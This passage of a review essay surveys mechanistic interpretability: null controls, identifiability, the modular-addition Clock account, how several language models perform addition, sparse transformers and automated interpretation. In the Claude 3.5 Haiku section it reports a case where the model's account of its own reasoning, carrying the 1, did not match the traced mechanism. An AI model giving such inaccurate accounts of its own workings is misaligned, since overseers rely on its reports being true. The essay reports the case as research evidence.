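Other methods have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested so many areas that some matched by chance.

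Méloux and colleagues did something similar with BERT, an early language model, using random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and checked whether its activations indicated if a review was positive. Several components of the activations correlated with the right label, and a probe predicted the label better than chance. They recommend repeating every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and believing a result only if it is clearly stronger in the trained one.

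They regard this as a very low bar, because a finding can pass it even when there are competing explanations. In an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and others searched toy networks exhaustively and found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. One cause is redundancy. If either of two parts is enough to produce an answer, a circuit with only the first part and a circuit with only the second both pass the usual tests.

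As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose that an investigator specify which interventions an explanation has to predict, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. If exactly one explanation then does best, the task is identifiable. They don't think any one explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but they argue that once the investigator has fixed the purpose, finding the best explanation is an objective problem.

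### Does the account of modular addition survive?

These results could support the view that every explanation of a network is just a plausible story, because if any algorithm fits any network, finding one that fits proves nothing about how the network works. This objection applies much less to the account of addition modulo 113 than to the Pythia results.

Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier transform instead of training an alignment map. The transform is a linear change of coordinates that long predates the network, and it has no adjustable parts that could learn the task. They chose the key frequencies by looking at the network, but the final formula had only five adjustable numbers. By contrast, the non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues used on the Pythia models were neural networks with up to eight layers.

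Comparison with random networks also supports the account, because their embeddings would not be concentrated in a few frequencies. Early in training, the network already got its training pairs right but did not yet depend on the key frequencies, so the method doesn't find rotation in every network that gives correct answers. Redundancy isn't a problem either, at least for the frequencies, because the network relies on each of the five key ones.

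The details of the account are not unique, as the dispute over Clock and Pizza showed. In Méloux and colleagues' terms, the frequencies the network depends on are probably identifiable by removing frequencies, but identifying how it combines a and b also requires other tests, such as gradient symmetry. The evidence that the network uses waves at five frequencies is therefore stronger than the evidence for calling its algorithm "Clock".

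Different descriptions are a problem only if they disagree. "The network adds modulo 113" and "the network adds angles at five frequencies" are both true, and the second is more detailed. If two proposed algorithms predict different results for some intervention, they can't both be right. The explanation is uncertain until someone runs that intervention, but this is normal in empirical science and doesn't mean that no causal explanation exists.

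### Does a compiled network have one true explanation?

Knowing where the weights of frac_prevs came from doesn't by itself exempt it from Sutter and colleagues' theorem, which has no premise about a network's origin. With a complicated enough map, someone could probably make a compiled network match an algorithm that it doesn't run.

Even simple maps allow more than one program. Another programmer could record which tokens are *not* "x", average those values and subtract the result from 1. This program describes the compiled network equally well, since a 1 in the `is_x` dimension means the same as a 0 in an imaginary "not x" dimension. The two programs predict the same result for every intervention on that dimension, so they are the same explanation in different notation.

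The original program has a special status, but only partly because it came first. The compressed sort_unique network also came from a known program, but that program no longer describes all its steps. In frac_prevs, Tracr labeled each variable's dimension before anyone ran the network, so the investigator doesn't need to train a map or choose one after seeing the results. The program then correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on those dimensions, which shows that the explanation is right.

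This suggests what to look for in trained networks, where no source code exists. An explanation has a similar status if it needs only a simple map, the investigator fixes that map before the decisive tests, and it predicts the effects of interventions on new inputs better than rival explanations do. The account of modular addition comes fairly close, although the investigators chose its map partly after looking at the network.

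### What a theorem about all transformers would need

frac_prevs is a transformer with an understandable causal explanation. A theorem that denies such explanations to transformers must therefore have a premise that frac_prevs fails, or use a standard of explanation that its own source code doesn't meet.

One suitable premise is that the task is complex, as in Suzuki and Wang's theorem. But then the result has little to do with transformers, because Suzuki and Wang's definition of AI covers any computable system, and Rao's covers any function. A database of a million birth dates is subject to the same limit even if its code is short and clear, because a complete description has to include the dates. Such a theorem can't support the idea that attention layers or learned weights are especially hard to explain.

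A stricter standard could require an explanation to reproduce every logit exactly. This would exclude the formula for modular addition but not frac_prevs, whose program determines its weights completely. It would also exclude most explanations in other sciences, which rarely predict every measurement exactly.

An impossibility theorem limited to trained networks would avoid the compiled counterexamples. It would still need a premise about the training data, because ordinary training on modular addition produces a structure that people can describe. Such a premise is easy to state for random answers, which have no short rule to learn. For natural text, nobody has proved that training must leave a network without readable structure. The complexity of the facts a network stores doesn't prove this, because a model could store an enormous number of facts in a form that investigators can look up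 one at a time.

Wen and colleagues rule out drawing conclusions from single components, and Sutter and colleagues rule out drawing them from unrestricted maps. A general impossibility result about methods would have to be much broader, covering investigators who study the whole network, use simple maps and test their predictions on new inputs.

The hardest premise to supply is a definition of understanding. These theorems use only length as a formal substitute, and length can't distinguish a long reference book from an equally long, disorganized text. A better definition might require that a person can understand each part separately and combine the parts needed for a given answer. A theorem based on that definition could be true of some transformers and false of others, so someone would still have to show whether it holds for a particular network. Kolmogorov complexity can't settle this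 in practice because no general procedure can compute it.

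## Whether the result carries over to large pretrained models

No theorem rules out an understandable explanation of a large language model, but that doesn't mean anyone can find one. The transformers that researchers have explained well each perform a single small task, and most have only one or two layers. A large pretrained language model has many more layers and learns to predict text of every kind.

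### What made the small networks easier to explain

The researchers who reverse-engineered the modulo-113 network already knew what function it computed. They could check every answer, and when they found cosines in the weights, they used school trigonometry to work out what to look for next. Nobody can write down the function that a language model is supposed to compute, because the next word of a news story, for example, depends on grammar, the story and the world. An investigator therefore has no formula to compare with the weights.

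The small networks also perform only one task, so removing a neuron tests everything it does. In a language model, one neuron may serve unrelated functions on different texts. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, but when they used a different dataset, the neuron responded to something else.

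Nanda and colleagues could run their network on all 12,769 possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^4699 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Any test of an explanation can cover only a tiny fraction of these, so it may miss the inputs where the explanation fails.

Each added layer multiplies the number of routes from input to output. The modulo-113 network has one attention layer and one MLP layer, while GPT-3 has 96 of each. Even with four layers, Huang and colleagues' D-RASP programs were unreadable before pruning. Small structureless errors in an explanation can also build up from layer to layer.

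In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) deliberately produced superposition to see how it affects neurons. They first trained a small language model in which each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but only eight can be active at once. Its neurons each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as loud noises. They then trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. A typical neuron in the copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron in the copy combined parts of the body, verbs after "they", certain words after "together" and expressions of time.

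A language model also stores a vast number of facts that don't follow from any rule, so by the complexity bound, a complete explanation of it would have to be long.

The published record poses a different problem, because researchers mostly write about what worked. Yip and colleagues reported how many of their 151 small networks fitted their account, so a reader can work out a success rate. Studies of large models rarely allow this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, is an exception. They traced the internal steps of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples in their paper come from these successes.

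Some of these obstacles look easier to remove than others. Better training might reduce superposition, and better tools might make deep models easier to analyze. But no training method will produce a formula for good writing or make it possible to test every text.

### Compressing terabytes into a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone should try to explain large models from the parts up. Researchers want an accurate explanation that a person can grasp, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. But an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so explaining the model in a paragraph would mean compressing it by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far simpler. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide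 whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

One line of code can replace the modulo-113 network, as the argument predicts, so file size is a poor guide to how complicated a computation is. A language model can do so many different things that it's hard to believe one line of code could replace it. But people can use an explanation without holding all of it in their heads, just as a mechanic can use a car's workshop manual to find out why the engine won't start without memorizing the manual.

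Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. Simplifying a model means leaving out the cases that follow no simple rule, and these are often where the risks are. In the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, researchers consider replacing the parts of GPT-4 with explanations of them and measuring how much of its advantage over simply predicting common words remains. One participant estimates that if less than 98% remains, the result is no better than GPT-3.5, the model before it. An explanation could therefore seem almost complete and still leave out everything that GPT-4 does better than GPT-3.5.

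Another participant replies that the important differences between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 come from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 is right. If so, an explanation that covers much less than 98% could still be useful, but only if it covers those places, and a single percentage can't show whether it does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past results in the field. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performs one task. They found components that seemed responsible, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In 2025, DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a short list of features. In one test, they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across many neurons, much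 as meteorologists study weather without tracking every molecule. The disappointing results are real, though Hendrycks is not a neutral judge, because he has helped develop methods of the kind he prefers.

### Are toy problems easier in kind?

Some critics think toy problems are a different and easier kind of problem, so solving them is poor practice for explaining large pretrained models. Explaining a network means finding a program that does what it does. Researchers usually choose toy tasks that people already know how to program, so they know roughly what to look for. But language models do many things that nobody knows how to program.

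This is only partly true of modular addition. Nanda and colleagues knew the task but not the algorithm. They didn't expect to find rotations, but they could recognise them because mathematicians had already worked out the theory of waves. A language model might use methods that nobody has the mathematics to describe yet.

Defenders of toy systems compare them to peas and mice. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of heredity from peas because he could cross them and count the results, and medical researchers test cancer drugs on mice. A small network likewise lets researchers develop their methods where they can check the answer. This is a good reason to study small networks, but many drugs that work in mice fail in people, and a method that works on a small network still has to be tested on large pretrained models.

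Some findings have partly carried over to larger models. Researchers worked out how induction heads operate in tiny transformers, then found heads that behave similarly in models with up to 13 billion parameters. But these heads may do much more than copy. Participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* estimate that replacing such a head with the strict copying rule would preserve only 10% to 20% of its contribution. The best-explained head they mention is in the smallest version of GPT-2 and stops the model from repeating certain words. That description accounts for 77% of the head's contribution, and a more specific one accounts for 30% to 40%.

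One participant concludes that models contain real structure that people can understand, together with a lot of mess. Lindsey and colleagues give a clear example of the structure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates features (patterns of activity that stand for recognisable things) for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which bypasses Texas, contributes to this simple answer.

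A large model isn't always harder to study than a small one. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5, groups of attention heads share keys and values. Venkatesh removed heads from each model, starting with the most important, until it lost 80% of its performance on a task. For recalling facts that all the models in a family knew, this took 50 heads in the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and one in a Qwen model of about the same size. For induction, it took 22 heads in that Pythia model and 6 in the Qwen model. Removing 6 was also enough in the largest Qwen model.

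The two model families also differ in their training data, so shared keys and values may not be the reason their results differ. Finding a critical head also doesn't explain what it does. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for recalling facts is in the first layer, so removing it may hurt recall simply by spoiling the input to everything that follows.

### How pretrained models add numbers

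Addition allows a fairly direct comparison, because researchers have studied it in both small transformers and language models.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock algorithm in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

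All three models store a number as a point on what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a helix. It combines a straight line, which records the number's size, with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 36 shares a position with 6 and 96, so this circle records the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. The position of a number a on the helix has nine values, which are a itself and, for each period T, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

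"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix by replacing the model's internal state at the first number in a sum with the state for a different number. For example, if the sum is 20 + 59 and the new state is the one for 36, the logit for 95 should rise. In the layer where this worked best, the model's own state for the new number raised the logit for the new answer by 8.34 on average. A state rebuilt from the nine helix values raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while one rebuilt from a nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 and rounding down, so the model probably stores more about numbers than the helix captures.

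Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those from 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 4,600 neurons, 1% of the total, are enough to get 80% of the sums right. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

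They could not find out how the MLP layers combine a and b. The original account of addition modulo 113 did not explain this either. Here, the name "Clock" is doubtful as a result, because Clock and Pizza both turn waves in a and b into waves in a + b, so either could produce the helix for a + b.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a different conclusion. They argue that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Another rule might apply whenever the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such rules each slightly raise the logit of the right answer, 158.

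The researchers first identified the heads and MLP layers that matter for arithmetic and replaced the activity of every other part with its average. On a scale where 0 means that every part is averaged and 1 is the intact model, the right answer's logit stayed at 0.96. This result locates the calculation but doesn't explain how it works. The evidence for the heuristics is less complete. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic, but it required only 60% of the examples to overlap. Accuracy started at 95%, and removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered it by an average of 29 points on the problems that heuristic applies to, and by less on other problems.

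Nikankin and colleagues also tried to explain the model's mistakes, which few accounts of small networks do. They expected the model to fail on problems that too few heuristics cover, but the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

The helix and the heuristics may be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron whose input is a wave of period 10 in a + b will be most active for sums with a particular last digit, which looks like a heuristic. Researchers still disagree about whether the model first computes the sum and then reads the answer from it, or gets the answer directly by combining many rules. In GPT-J, the helix for a + b fits the internal state at the last position very well, which supports the first explanation. The evidence is weaker for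 Llama 3.1 8B.

Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a network with 30 million features to replace the model's MLP neurons and kept the model's own attention patterns. They then traced which features contributed to an answer and tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

For 36 + 59, one calculation estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other calculation finds the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, the two results give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. The trace showed no such steps, which supports Sarkar's warning about models' explanations of themselves.

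The feature for adding 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. In one example, the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong causal evidence because the explanation predicts both that the answer will change and what its new last digit will be.

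| Study | Model studied most closely | Explanation | How much it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | numbers as helices | about 75% of the performance of the selected neurons |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | many simple rules | 96% for the location of the calculation; 91% of the top neurons match a rule |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | rough size and last digit in parallel | no overall figure for addition; insight on about a quarter of prompts of all kinds |

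These percentages measure different things, so they don't show which explanation is best. Adding two small numbers is among the simplest things a language model does, yet all of these explanations are less complete than the one for the modulo-113 network, where formulas could replace most of the neurons without any loss of accuracy.

### Training language models to be readable

Researchers can also train language models to be more like the small cases. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

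They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

The circuit for closing a string has only 12 components and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

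Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Huang and colleagues' network also used averages to match brackets, but this model doesn't correct for the length of the text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the signal, which should make the model close nested lists with only one bracket. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation therefore predicted a mistake nobody had been looking for, which an explanation made up to fit the model's past behaviour would be unlikely to do.

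The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

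The circuits are also less separate from the rest of the network than they appear in the diagrams. The string-closing circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections that its main parts have. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. They concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

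In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues built a model that limits how many neurons can be active instead of how many weights it has. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and they trained it on short children's stories. To predict text as well as an ordinary model, it needs MLP layers eight times as wide. An AI system described what activates each of 100 neurons, then used the descriptions to predict when those neurons would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

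Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 of its roughly 41,000 neurons set to zero, the probability is still 95% as high. Removing just those 11 cuts it to a fifth. The researchers tried 15 more prompts and found circuits this accurate for 14 of them, with a median of 12 neurons. But each circuit explains only one prompt and consists only of MLP neurons, so it doesn't show how the attention heads move information. Korznikov and colleagues also say that a model of this size can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

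### Explaining a substitute for the model

Since readable models take so much compute, researchers often study a readable network that imitates an ordinary one, such as the replacement network for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In another version, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with maps that translate between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

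An explanation of a substitute model is true of the original only where the two compute the same thing. ProPublica's model of COMPAS did not always match COMPAS, and the replacement networks that researchers use to interpret language models can differ from the originals in every layer. Ladner and Althoff found substantial gaps between language models and their replacement networks. In GPT-2, the gaps were larger in later layers. Training the replacement networks differently made the gaps much smaller, so the gaps are at least partly due to the replacement networks rather than the language models.

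Lindsey and colleagues add an error term for each prompt to correct for the differences between the replacement network and the original model. The error terms show how much of an answer is unexplained, but nobody can interpret them. The researchers say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### How far automation has got

As of late 2026, nobody has completely explained a language model of useful size. Even for the small sparse models, researchers have explained only selected circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. Only one of the six research directions it compares aims for complete understanding. Others have more modest goals, such as improving safety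 on particular tasks.

Much of the difficulty is the amount of work, some of which has become easier. Lindsey and colleagues say that once the replacement network is built, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanism behind an answer within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two. Checking it takes longer. The analysis is far faster than DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, where researchers spent months on one task, but it covers only one prompt at a time, and the method doesn't always work.

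AI systems can now do some of the interpreting as well. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automated the narrow task of finding when a single weight matters. Their program sets one weight to zero and records where in a body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to predict where the weight matters. One function might pick out words such as "called" and "shouted".

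The program tests each function by restoring the weight only where the function predicts that it matters. This should undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else instead should undo at most 25%. The function also can't apply to more than half of the text, since otherwise a function that applied everywhere would pass. The best function then has to work on ten new samples of text.

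| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only the nonzero weights in the MLP layers. Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights in OpenAI's model still have no reliable description. The descriptions also specify only when a weight matters, not what it contributes or how it works with other weights. At 100 attempts per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would need 7 trillion attempts, and in an ordinary model nearly all would fail.

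Language models have translated a whole network back into code, but the network was Goworek and colleagues' small one for playing Breakout. When the network being explained is itself a language model, automation has so far reduced the work needed to label its parts, but nobody has shown that automation can combine those labels into an account of the whole model.

Testing also matters more when an AI system writes the descriptions, because it can produce plausible ones in unlimited numbers. In Pythia-70m, about 12% of the weights had a description that worked on the text it was written from, but only one in thirty of those descriptions worked reliably on new text. Noise may explain part of the drop, since many single weights have very small effects. Even so, nobody could have identified the few good descriptions without testing them on new text.
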